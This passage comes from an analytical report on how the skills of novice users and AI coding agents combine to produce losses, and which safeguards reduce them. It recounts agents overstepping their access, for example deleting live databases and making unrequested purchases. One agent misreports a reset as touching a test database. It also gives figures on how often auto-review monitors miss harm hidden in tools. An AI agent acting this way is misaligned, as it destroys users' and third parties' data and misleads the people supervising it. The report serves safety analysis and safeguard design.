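where E is the average over tasks and Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In both kinds of task, the agent's rate is 4 percentage points from its average and the owner's is 27.5 points from hers, in the same direction. The covariance is therefore 0.04 × 0.275 = 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points, which is the difference between 3.45% and 4.55%.

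*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies this formula to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. The formula comes from Eckhardt and Lee, who used it for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. They saw that some inputs are hard for every team, so the programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson confirmed this with 27 independently written programs. Ghanem expects a person and a model to have less in common than two models do, because they learn in different ways, but says anyone relying on this difference should measure it for the particular pair.

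He suggests doing so by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own errors by the reviewer's miss rate on errors planted by someone else. In the invented example, five-sixths of the agent's errors occur in infrastructure tasks, so the owner misses 76% of them. In an exam with equal numbers of planted familiar and infrastructure errors, she would miss 57.5%. The ratio is therefore 1.32, where 1 would mean that the two fail independently.

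The covariance can also be negative. Suppose an accountant's agent makes mistakes in 2% of its Python tasks and 10% of its bookkeeping tasks, and the accountant misses 85% of the Python mistakes but only 30% of the bookkeeping mistakes. The averages are again 6% and 57.5%, yet the accountant misses a mistake in only 2.35% of tasks. The insurer would charge the accountant and the recipe site's owner the same premium, although the owner has nearly twice as many losses.

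### When the pair adds nothing

Separate ratings are enough if the covariance is zero and neither party's rate depends on the other. The covariance is zero if either rate is the same for every task. For example, if a user misses 85% of errors on every task, multiplying the average rates gives the right answer. The correction for covariance may therefore matter less for a complete beginner than for someone like Jer Crane of PocketOS, who knew most of his business well but not what his token could do.

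The insurer could also account for covariance without testing pairs. It could give each agent and each user one rating for familiar tasks and another for infrastructure, multiply the agent's rating by the user's for each kind of task, and average the two products. For the owner, this gives the correct 4.55%. Covariance alone therefore shows only that the ratings were too coarse.

More detailed ratings can't solve the problem if the agent makes more errors with some users than with others. This seems likely, since the user decides what to tell the agent and what it can access. If the owner's short requests raised the agent's error rate on infrastructure from 10% to 20%, harm would get through in 8.8% of her tasks. A test in which experts wrote the requests would not have revealed this increase. Her miss rate may also depend on the agent, because a confident report can discourage her from checking.

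Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, ran into this problem with software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a specialist. The covariance formula describes how often both overlook a cancer, provided that the marks don't change how the specialist looks at the film. Because they might, the researchers also gave a formula that allows for any such influence:

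P(human fails) = P(human fails if the machine succeeds) × P(machine succeeds) + P(human fails if the machine fails) × P(machine fails)

Their example uses made-up but realistic numbers. Easy cases make up 90% of the cancers. The software fails to mark 7% of the easy cases and 41% of the difficult ones. The specialist misses 14% of the easy cases that the software has marked and 18% of those it hasn't. For difficult cases, the specialist misses 40% of those marked and 90% of those unmarked. Overall, 18.9% of cancers go undetected. Cutting the software's failure rate on easy cases to a tenth lowers this only to 18.7%, because the specialist hardly needed help with them. The same improvement on the difficult cases, which are much rarer, lowers it to 17.1%.

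Even perfect software would leave 16.6% of cancers undetected, because the specialist makes the final decision and can dismiss a cancer that the software has marked. A perfect coding agent would leave fewer losses, because it would make no mistakes for the owner to overlook, but she could still ask it to do something harmful.

Formal research on combining human and machine judgments often makes assumptions that don't fit a novice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) assumes that neither party sees the other's answer before giving its own, an acknowledged idealization. It also assumes that the human is right more than half the time, both when the problem is present and when it is absent. The owner reads the agent's report before she judges the work, and she catches only 15% of its infrastructure errors. Results that rely on these assumptions are therefore weak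 evidence of whether she and her agent complement each other.

### Five levels of dependence

Analysts of nuclear power plants needed to estimate how much one failure raises the chance of the next, but they rarely had the data to calculate it. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gave them five levels of dependence to choose from. Each level has a formula for the chance that a second task fails once the first has failed, based on the chance that the second task fails on its own. Idaho National Engineering & Environmental Laboratory's *SPAR HRA Worksheet* (1999), a form for such analyses, uses the same formulas for moderate and high dependence.

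Suppose an agent uses the wrong database address in 1% of its tasks, and a user who checked the address independently would miss the mistake 30% of the time.

| Dependence | Formula | User's miss rate after the agent's mistake | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 30% | 0.30% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 33.5% | 0.34% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 40% | 0.40% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 65% | 0.65% |
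| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1.00% |

At high dependence, the agent and the user fail together more than twice as often as they would if the user's check were independent. At complete dependence, the check catches none of the agent's errors.

Choosing the level takes judgment, which Swain and Guttmann illustrate with a tax return. Someone who checks a column of figures by adding it again in the same order has high dependence. Adding from the bottom up makes the dependence low but not zero, because they may again misread a badly written 3 as an 8. A tax firm that works from a customer's believable but false list of expenses depends completely on the customer and can't catch the error. The owner's check is almost completely dependent if she asks the agent whether it used the right database, and nearly independent if she asks the hosting company's staff. She can make the better check without learning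 anything about databases, but she has to think of it.

The formulas have weak support. The low, moderate and high levels move the failure rate about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from N to certainty, and Swain and Guttmann chose these percentages because they produced believable answers. They advise analysts to use real data instead whenever it is available. Yang and Park are revising the formulas with experimental results in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (THERP is the handbook's method). The handbook also leaves out cases in which one failure makes the next less likely, because Swain and Guttmann thought these were rare in power plants. Such cases may be more common with coding agents, since the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues seemed to check more successfully just after a visible failure.

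### The user and the agent as one system

Hollnagel and Woods, in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), object to dividing the work between a person and a machine. They treat a person and the technology that person uses, such as a driver and a car, as one system and study how well it keeps a situation under control. What the system includes depends on the question. A study of braking might include only the driver and the car, while a study of traffic jams would also need the road and the other drivers. For the recipe site, the owner and the agent may be enough to explain why a button doesn't work, but explaining why the members' data was never recovered also requires including the hosting company and its backups.

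This approach also highlights how the same system changes over time. Hollnagel and Woods describe several modes of control, from strategic, in which people plan well ahead, to scrambled, in which they choose their next action almost at random. On Thursday afternoon, the owner was working calmly through a list of improvements. By 9 pm she was typing "put everything back now". Her average miss rate would poorly predict what she and the agent would do that evening.

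If a person and a machine form a new system, it could perform better or worse than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI on their own, and to do worse when the AI outperformed them. It also tended to do worse on decisions, such as judging whether a review is fake, while results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something.

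This is a reason not to assume that adding a human reviewer always makes an agent safer. The owner is much worse than the agent at databases, so her corrections might do harm. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and they mostly measured the accuracy of answers, not damage to live systems. The result also partly supports separate ratings, because knowing which party did better alone helped predict whether combining the two would improve performance.

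### A control structure for the recipe site

Nancy Leveson, who had tested the 27 programs with Knight, later developed a way to analyze accidents that doesn't require failure rates. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst diagrams who controls what, which commands pass down and what information comes back. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of the state of what it controls, and accidents often happen because that picture is wrong. The table lists the links for a novice, an agent and a cloud service.

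| From | To | What passes | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Agent | Requests, passwords, approvals, the order to stop | She supplies a password that permits deletion |
| Agent | Cloud service | Commands | It resets the live database |
| Cloud service | Agent | Command output, test results | The output confirms the reset but doesn't identify the data as live |
| Agent | Owner | Reports | It reports that it reset a test database |
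| Cloud service | Owner | The website, the hosting dashboard | The recipe pages look normal, and she doesn't open the dashboard |

In Leveson's method, the analyst then looks for four ways a command can be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a necessary command, as when the owner doesn't press Esc. It may give a harmful one, as when the agent sends the reset. It may give the right command at the wrong time, as when it runs a migration before making a backup. Or it may stop a command too soon or continue it too long, as when the agent keeps a powerful password after the task is finished.

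The drawing shows that the operator gets information directly from the cloud service, while the owner gets most of hers from the agent she is supposed to supervise, so any errors in the agent's process model can reach her too. This problem would affect her miss rate, but it couldn't be identified from the rate alone. Training her to read the agent's reports more carefully wouldn't solve it.

Adding the hosting company to the drawing would show who decides the default permissions and who can restore the data. A drawing of the PocketOS accident would also include the customers who turned up to collect rental cars, although they controlled nothing in it. The method finds ways harm could happen but doesn't estimate how often it will, so it can't replace the insurer's calculation. It is more useful for deciding which rates the insurer should measure.

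### The agent alone

The case for rating only the agent gets stronger as agents improve. If the agent's error rate on infrastructure tasks fell from 10% to 0.1%, even an owner who missed every error would suffer harm in only one such task in 1,000, so there would be little reason to measure her miss rate.

Progress has been fast enough to take this seriously. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

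People may use this improvement to assign longer tasks. Suppose that a model with a 27-hour horizon is equally likely to fail in each hour of work. Its chance of failing a task that takes L hours is then

1 − 0.5^(L/27)

If failures were spread evenly over time, the newer model, with its 27-hour horizon, would fail 2.5% of one-hour tasks, 19% of eight-hour tasks and 50% of 27-hour tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon fails half of its one-hour tasks, so the newer model would be 20 times less likely to fail the same job. But a user who now assigns jobs 27 times as long would still see half of them fail. Real failures are not spread evenly over time, and METR counts any task the model doesn't complete as a failure, so most of these failures are harmless. The calculation shows only that a better agent doesn't guarantee fewer failures per assignment.

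Users may also give better agents wider access. An owner who once let an agent edit recipe pages may later have it manage payments, so a rarer mistake can do more damage. The insurer's bill depends on all of these:

expected loss = number of tasks × agent's error rate × user's miss rate × average damage

If the agent works for a whole day between reports, the user's miss rate approaches 100%. The agent's error rate then does predict how often mistakes turn into harm, because the user catches almost none of them in time. The user would still influence the risk by choosing the task, the agent's access and the backups. Better agents could reduce that influence, for example by asking which accounts are test accounts before deleting any.

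The agent-only model will probably become more accurate for a particular task with fixed access. It forecasts total losses much less reliably, because people can change what they delegate as quickly as the agents improve.

### Blame and the user alone

After Crane described how PocketOS lost its database, someone replied on X that his post was a scathing indictment of AI and "also 100% this guy's fault". Boran (2026), in *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI*, calls this the most viral response and considers it harsh but "not entirely wrong". In her view, Crane gave an agent broad, unsupervised access to live systems and left it a token whose permissions he had never understood. She attributes this to vibe coding. The label doesn't fit well, because PocketOS kept a separate staging environment and had written safety rules for its agent.

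Boran also accepts that Cursor's agent had a history of overstepping and that Railway contributed by keeping the backups with the data. These criticisms are compatible with the criticism of Crane. A narrower token would have prevented the loss, and so would an agent that stopped to ask. Railway could have prevented it by applying its 48-hour delay to the older API. Because each party could have prevented the whole loss, their shares of the blame don't have to add up to 100%.

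Blame depends on what people owed to others and could reasonably have known, but predicting another loss requires knowing whether something about them makes it more likely. Suppose that 1,000 customers use the same host, that 600 of them have left a powerful token in a file, and that an agent finds and misuses the token at three of those 600. An observer might reasonably blame the three victims, but the other 597 made the same mistake and lost nothing, so a customer with such a token has only a 0.5% chance of a loss. A mistake this common suggests that the host makes powerful tokens too easy to create, as Railway conceded about its own setup process, and doesn't identify unusually careless users.

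Blame can still affect future losses. Ghanem argues that people who expect to answer for a decision make it more carefully. This could help someone who knows which decision is dangerous. But Crane thought his token was for web domains, so he would not have known to replace it even if he had expected public criticism.

Some evidence supports the user-only model. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners missed about twice the share of silent defects that advanced programmers missed. If the same were true of harmful mistakes on live systems, beginners would have about twice as many losses with the same agent. It would be more direct to take users who have lost data and follow them as they switch to another agent and host, but no public records track this.

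### The configuration

Wang and colleagues argue that failures depend more on the configuration than on the model's competence. In the incidents they studied, the outcome depended on how much the agent did between the user's contributions, whether the user contributed anything before the consequential step, and whether anyone could undo the result. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 with his card. An agent that could only report what it found would have given him a list. The journalist's expertise makes little difference here.

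In another of their incidents, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place. The member had no connection with the agent or its user. The booking system's permissions and the member who lost the place are both outside the pair, so Wang and colleagues' argument implies that the pair is too small a unit, though they do not say this.

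Their evidence is weaker than their argument because they compared reports of different incidents and did not run the same model on the same task in different configurations. ROGUE-AI came closer to doing so by rebuilding incidents with and without the hazard that had caused them. The table compares how much each factor changed the outcome.

| Factor | What researchers compared | Results | Approximate ratio |
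|---|---|---|---|
| User's skill at review | Beginners and advanced programmers | 83% and 43% of silent defects missed | 2 |
| Agent's model | Six models on the same subset of incidents | Harm in 12% to 35% of sessions | 3 |
| Hazard in the task or environment | Five models with and without the hazard | Harm in at least 18% and at most 1% of sessions | At least 18 |

These ratios suggest that configuration has a larger effect than skill, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. ROGUE-AI chose hazards that had already caused harm, so removing them was bound to make a large difference. The programmers in the review experiment were not chosen because their lack of skill had caused harm. Some of the hazards were also in the request rather than the configuration.

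A bigger difficulty is that users often choose the configuration, so it already reflects part of the user's risk. The experienced operator created a read-only account for the agent, while the owner pasted in a password that let it delete everything. An insurer that compared restricted and unrestricted accounts would find fewer losses with the restricted ones, but some of that difference would come from the other habits of experts, who would own more of the restricted accounts. An insurer that compared only novices and experts with the same access would miss the losses that novices have because they grant more access.

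How much the pair matters can depend on the configuration. A restricted configuration can make some losses impossible for any user and agent. But an agent that has to change a live database needs some access to it, and the user's and agent's abilities may then matter a great deal. It seems best for an insurer to ask about the configuration first, and researchers could find out whether it also needs to know about the pair.

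### An experiment to decide the question

A test would have to vary the user, the agent and the configuration together. Ma and colleagues have shown that varying the user is practical. In their two-hour sessions, novices and experts had the same task, agent and underlying model. But because they used only one agent, Ma and colleagues could not test whether the difference between novices and experts depends on the agent.

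Earlier research gives reasons to expect that the effect of AI might depend on the user's skill. Ma and colleagues cite some studies in which AI helped weaker workers most, others in which it helped experts most, and others in which it slowed experts down. These studies used different tasks and AI systems, so they can't settle the question.

In the proposed experiment, half the participants would have experience running live databases and half would have none. Researchers would rate each participant's experience with the tasks before the session. Each participant would look after a copy of a small business's website, with made-up customers, and carry out ordinary requests such as adding a like button or fixing a database error. Some tasks would contain a hazard, such as a settings file that lists the live database's address as the test database's address. To give participants a reason to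 protect the data, researchers would pay them a bonus if every customer record was intact and private at the end.

The researchers would assign participants at random to one of two agents. It would be better if the agents differed in what they tell the user, since models differed fairly little in the ROGUE-AI experiment. One could state which system it was about to change and which checks it had not run, while the other could give a short, confident summary. Each participant's agent would have either full access to the live database or access only to a copy, with a backup out of its reach. Two levels of each factor make eight groups.

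The outcome would be whether any records were missing or exposed once the participant had declared the work finished and had an hour to repair any damage. Counting only the agent's destructive commands would ignore the user's ability to recover. The researchers could then fit this model:

log(loss rate) = baseline + user + agent + configuration + (user × agent) + (user × configuration) + (agent × configuration) + (user × agent × configuration)

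Adding the logarithms of rates is the same as multiplying the rates, so separate ratings of users and agents are enough within a configuration if its user × agent term is zero. A nonzero term would mean that switching agents changes the risk by a different factor for novices than for experts. The invented loss rates below are for tasks with a hazard and full access.

| User | Agent that states its checks | Agent with a confident summary |
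|---|---|---|
| Expert | 20% | 30% |
| Novice | 30% | 45% if separate ratings work; 70% in a strong pair effect |

Switching to the confident agent raises the experts' losses by half. If it also raises the novices' losses by half, from 30% to 45%, nobody needs to test the pair. If the novices' losses rise to 70% instead, the estimate from the separate ratings is too low by a factor of 70/45, or 1.56. The interaction term is the logarithm of that factor.

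The researchers would have to decide in advance to compare ratios. In percentage points, the separate-ratings row already looks like an interaction, because switching agents adds 10 points for experts and 15 for novices. They would also have to compare within each kind of task. Otherwise, a correlation between the agent's weak spots and the user's could be mistaken for an effect of one on the other.

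The researchers would need roughly 370 sessions in each of the table's four groups, or about 1,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the table. If each participant completed four sessions, they would need somewhat more than 370 people, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for its study of approval prompts, so an experiment of this size is realistic. Finding enough people who know how to run a database would probably be the hardest part. The groups restricted to a copy could be smaller, since they would mainly be used to test whether losses nearly disappeared.

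Smaller interactions would be much harder to detect. A study of 1,500 sessions that found no significant interaction should therefore report how large an interaction it could rule out. If the true factor could still be 1.3, an insurer might ignore it, but a company choosing an agent for a million novices probably should not.

The experiment would also need a group of users who set up the agent's access themselves. Suppose novices and experts have similar losses when the researchers assign the access, but novices lose far more than experts when users choose it. Inexperience would then matter mainly because of how novices configure the agent's access, and an insurer could learn most of what it needs by inspecting the account. If novices lose more even with assigned access, and the difference is much greater with one agent than with the other, the insurer would have to rate the user and agent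 as a pair.

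## Safeguards that do not rely on the user's expertise

Nobody has run that experiment, but companies that host novices' apps have to choose safeguards now. Some safeguards would protect the recipe site's owner even if she had never heard of them, while others require her to understand a warning or know as much as a database administrator. The table starts with the safeguards that require the least knowledge.

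| Safeguard | What the user must do | When it acts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live databases | Nothing, if the host sets them up | Before a command reaches live data | A change can work on one database and fail on the other |
| Narrow credentials and sandboxes | Nothing, if someone else sets the limits | Before a command reaches live data | Some legitimate work fails |
| Delayed deletion | Notice the loss in time | Between the command and permanent loss | Unwanted data lingers |
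| Backups the agent can't reach | Ask for a restore | After the loss | Storage, and the loss of newer data |
| Spending caps | Choose an amount | While costs build up | A busy site may go offline |
| Automatic review | Nothing, until the reviewer gives up | Before an action | Delays and false alarms |
| Plain warnings and questions | Understand the consequence | Before an action | Interruptions |
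| Tests of stated intentions | Say what the app should do | After the agent edits the code | Time, and no protection for what goes unsaid |
| Reading diffs and commands | Know the field | Before an action or after an edit | Hours of work and training |

### Limits and copies that the host provides

Replit's main change after Lemkin's loss was to give published apps their own production database. Its chief executive promised this on July 20, 2025, two days after the loss came to light, along with a fix for the agent's missing documentation, TechTarget reported. According to heise online, all users would get the separate database within weeks without having to do anything. After complaints about ignored code freezes, the chief executive also promised a chat-only mode that would let users plan without risk to their code, according to The Stack.

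Replit still doesn't separate development and production databases automatically for everyone. On its current infrastructure, it creates the production database when the user publishes, if the development database contains data. Users with an older type of database have to turn on a setting themselves, and a novice who doesn't know why two databases matter has little reason to look for it.

The structures of the two databases can also become different. The recipe site's "column likes does not exist" error arose because a migration had run only on the test copy. Replit's publishing step copies changes to tables and columns but not triggers, which are rules the database runs automatically when data changes. If the agent used a trigger to count likes, the counter could work in the preview but stay at zero on the live site. These faults are much easier to repair than an empty members' table.

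No study has compared novices' losses with and without separate databases, but ROGUE-AI provides indirect evidence that separation helps. Harm nearly disappeared once the researchers removed hazards such as a test suite connected to live data, and that result didn't depend on an expert watching the agent.

Narrow credentials protect live data that the agent has to use. Snowflake, which hosts business data, describes one design in *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026). The design limits what an agent can do on a user's behalf and never grants a permission the user lacks. The limit applies only while an agent is active, so the user doesn't need a second account. But an administrator has to set the limit, and the recipe site has no administrator.

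Railway offers agents a connection that needs no token on the user's disk. The user logs in through a browser and picks which projects the agent may use, and the resulting tokens soon expire. With this connection, the PocketOS agent would have had no token to find in a file. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection when he writes that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. He also says Railway will review how users choose what a token can access.

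Code editors now restrict agents in a similar way. Zed turned on sandboxing by default in version 1.14, and the operating system enforces the limits. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that users had been allowing too many commands to run without approval, including some through seemingly harmless tools such as "find". Cursor decided to build a sandbox without network access instead of offering ever more detailed lists of commands.

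Written rules give less predictable protection. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested one rules file on four coding agents. Most of the boundary incidents came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, while Claude Code never used a token it found. A novice who relies on such a file therefore has to choose the right agent, which she is unlikely to know how to do.

### Time to undo the damage

On May 1, 2026, a week after PocketOS lost its database, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the dashboard's 48-hour delay on deleting volumes now also applied to deletions through the API. Railway also began delaying the deletion of the backups. The lack of a delay had affected at least one other customer. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, someone asked for help recovering a volume deleted on April 13, and an employee replied that deletion through the API was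 immediate and permanent.

Railway also emails a link for cancelling the deletion. For a novice, the email may matter as much as the delay, because she can learn from it, without relying on the agent, that she can still get the data back.

The delay can confuse users. The Railway user meirelon kept repeating the delete command and reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that it wasn't working, since the volumes still appeared in the list. The volumes were in their 48-hour waiting period. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful way to delete them.

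A bigger limitation is that the delay covers only whole volumes. If an agent resets the recipe site's database, it erases the volume's contents but not the volume itself, so the owner needs a backup. On May 15, Railway added point-in-time recovery for Postgres, a common type of database. Users can now restore their data as it was at a chosen moment. The owner may not know that backups exist, so a host could email her whenever a large table suddenly shrinks.

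Backups also reduce privacy. If a member closes her account because she wants her address deleted, the address stays in the backups until they expire.

A $50 spending cap would have helped the user with the $2,400 Azure bill. The database alone cost about $12.50 a day, so the cap would have stopped it after four days. However, a cap can take a site offline on its busiest day. Railway added usage limits to its command-line tool in July. If the tool can also raise a limit, an agent with the owner's login could do the same, so the host would be safer requiring the owner to confirm any increase by email.

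### Plain statements of consequence

A novice could answer an approval prompt more sensibly if it read "This will delete 3,012 member accounts, and there is no backup". But an agent that has mistaken the live database for the test one would write "This will reset the test database".

The statement would be more reliable if software worked out the effects by running the command somewhere safe. Caper, a system that Wu, Chen and colleagues present in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), does this. It saves a snapshot of the project, runs the command in a sandbox without network access, and records which files changed and which secrets the command read. It then passes a short report to an AI model, which checks whether those effects fit the user's request. If the check fails, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

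In one test, the user asked for a database migration with the command "make migrate", which also dropped three tables. Nobody could have known this from the command's name. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its reviewer blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration.

The owner could understand "this migration removes three tables" without reading code. However, Caper gives its reports to an AI model, and Wu, Chen and colleagues didn't test them on people. Caper also can't undo what happens outside its sandbox. If the command deletes a database at a hosting company, Caper can record the attempted connection but can't show what would have been deleted. Previewing the deletion would require a copy of the live database.

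### Questions at the right moment

An agent can also ask before it acts. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. But if an agent asks about everything, users will stop reading its questions, as happens with approval prompts.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns when to ask the developer. Hedwig records whether the developer approves, rejects or corrects its proposals. A simple statistical model uses this history to estimate whether the next action needs a check-in, based on 13 features such as the size of the change, its sensitivity and how often the developer has rejected similar ones. Depending on the score, Hedwig goes ahead silently, goes ahead but mentions the action in a summary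 line, or stops and asks. Developers can also set firm rules, such as a ban on editing a certain folder, which the program enforces separately from the AI model.

The design drew on a survey of 21 software engineers, 20 of whom had at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only for something risky or unexpected. Unlike these engineers, the owner of the recipe site might not realize that "run the migration" is a milestone.

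Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations, using invented histories in place of real users. Another AI model judged that a cautious developer would want to be asked about four of the operations. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, with the same preferences written in a rules file, asked about two of the four. For a permissive developer, the judge thought neither tool needed to ask, but Hedwig still asked four times, while Claude Code never did. The test is too small to show how well Hedwig would work in practice, even for experts.

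Reducing check-ins because a user approves often could harm novices. Hedwig does this for users who approve at least 90% of its proposals, and Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. If a novice approves everything because she doesn't understand it, Hedwig would treat her approvals as trust and ask her less often. It would be safer to base check-ins on what an action could destroy.

### FlowCheck: letting users state what they want

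A novice can't say how the code should work, but she can often say what the app should do. FlowCheck, which Vir and colleagues published in 2026, lets her turn such expectations into tests by clicking on the app. She fills in the template "When I take this action, these update" by selecting, say, the "Apply" button for a discount code and then the cart total. FlowCheck converts this into a constraint:

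P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

The constraint means that whenever the user clicks the button, the app must write a new total that depends on the code she entered. A probability of 0 would mean that the app must never write such a total. FlowCheck then uses CodeQL, a tool for searching code, to look for any path from the click that breaks the constraint. It doesn't run the app or use an AI model to judge the code, so the same code and constraint always give the same result.

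To find out what such a tool should detect, Vir and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each create four apps in four stages. They found 23 distinct failures and sorted them into five groups:

- The visible result was wrong, as when clicking a thumbnail opened a different picture.
- A later request made the system drop an earlier rule. For example, tasks could jump from "not started" to "finished" after a redesign, although a rule forbade it.
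- A feature that the screen advertised was missing, such as an archive area that invited users to drop cards there but ignored them.
- A change broke something that had worked. After one redesign, task cards no longer showed their status.
- The app failed to save data properly. One speaker list vanished when the page reloaded.

FlowCheck's constraints could fully express and check 11 of the 23 failures (48%).

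For the main evaluation, the researchers built four apps modeled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack and wrote 14 to 21 constraints for each. An agent then planted 30 violations. FlowCheck caught all 30 with no false alarms. The best AI model, Claude Opus 4.7 with the most detailed of three prompts, found 26. The models sometimes identified a planted fault but then dismissed it as intentional.

This comparison favors FlowCheck, because the researchers gave it the exact expectations that the planted faults violated, while the models had to infer what might be wrong. It shows that FlowCheck translates and checks constraints accurately, but not that a novice would think of the right ones. Vir and colleagues plan a user study with vibe coders but have not yet done one.

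AI models may be able to help novices write constraints. On one of the apps, when the models wrote constraints before looking for faults, Claude found 6 of the 7 faults instead of 5, DeepSeek found 5 instead of 3, and Gemini found 4 instead of 3. But only 34% to 44% of Claude's constraints were valid, mostly because of mistakes in names and syntax.

The owner could use FlowCheck to require that the total on her cookbook page depend on refunds as well as purchases. This would catch code that ignored refunds, but not code that added them instead of subtracting them, because FlowCheck checks where a value comes from, not how it is calculated. It also can't fully check apps built with React or Vue, two popular frameworks that assemble the page while it runs. Its constraints describe what happens after a click, so they wouldn't reveal that the site has no backups.

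### Letting software approve actions

Automatic review takes the decision away from the user, which is attractive if her approval is a weak safeguard. By November 12, 2026, Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's database, introduced its version, Auto-review, the following June and made it the default for new users. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands the user has already allowed run immediately, others run in a sandbox if they can, and an AI classifier judges the rest. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and can read the contents of a script. They don't mention PocketOS, so the accident may not have prompted the change.

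The PocketOS command needed the network, so it would presumably have reached the classifier, which might well have detected that nobody had asked for a deletion. But Cursor calls Auto-review a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) traces 10,000 actions in an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use of Codex. The sandbox handles 9,280 of them, and a second agent reviews the other 720. The second agent rejects seven, and in four of those cases Codex finds a safer way to continue. The user therefore has to answer three questions instead of 720.

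How many dangerous actions get through depends heavily on the test.

| Reviewer | Dangerous cases | Share it failed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's Auto-review | Invented actions that exceeded the user's request | 9.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with an OpenAI model as reviewer | Harm hidden inside a tool | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm |
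| Caper, with the same OpenAI model | Harm hidden inside a tool | 7.8% of tasks ended in harm |

In the first three tests, a reviewer could often recognize the danger from the request and the command. In the other two, Wu, Chen and colleagues hid the danger in a script or program that the command started. Without a reviewer, 71.6% of those tasks ended in harm, so auto mode helped only a little. Anthropic's own models might have been better reviewers, but they would still have lacked the information in Caper's report.

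The report also reduced false alarms. For each dangerous task, the researchers made a harmless version with the same request and command. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report and 1.0% with it. The median delay was about three seconds per command.

Willison (2026) objects to relying on AI reviewers and prefers a sandbox that predictably restricts access to files and network connections. That seems the right priority for novices, who can't tell when a reviewer has made a mistake. But a sandbox can't determine whether a permitted change to a live database is sensible, so an AI reviewer is still useful.

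### When the second model has the same blind spots

A second AI model can also review finished code, but models tend to miss similar things, which limits how much this helps the owner. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2% in the defects they found. It also cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more alike among larger and more accurate models, so this problem may grow as agents improve.

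Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and a reviewer that generally catches 80% of errors shares the agent's blind spot for 40 of them. If the reviewer catches none of those 40 and 80% of the other 60, it finds 48 errors. A novice who has read that the reviewer catches 80% would be far too confident in its review.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the remedy is a check against something outside the models, such as a precise statement of what the program must do. It acknowledges finding no study that directly measured the failures that writer and reviewer models share when they lack such a statement. FlowCheck's constraints are one way for a novice to provide that statement.

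LLM reviewers also report errors that aren't there. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed instructions could make models more likely to criticize correct code. A novice user can't tell a false alarm from a real one, so she will probably ask the agent to fix both, and the unnecessary fix may break working code. For this reason, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) counts the faults a review introduces as well as those it removes.

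### Asking more of the user

Reading diffs and commands puts the burden back on the user, and the owner of the recipe site can't read either.

Training could teach novices to use safeguards, although warnings about danger seem a poor way to start. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who were more worried about security and privacy were no more likely to use safeguards. For most kinds of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm gave approval without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports from people who already program, and they don't show how training would affect novices.

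Showing people their own mistakes looks more promising. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, it seemed to help programmers find silent defects. A hosting company could offer something similar by letting novices practice on a copy of their own site with a few planted faults. This would take users some hours, and nobody has tested whether it works for people who can't code.

### Training or access limits

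In the insurer's invented example, harm got through in 4.55% of the owner's tasks, half of which involved infrastructure. Suppose training halves her miss rate on infrastructure, or access limits stop 80% of the agent's infrastructure errors.

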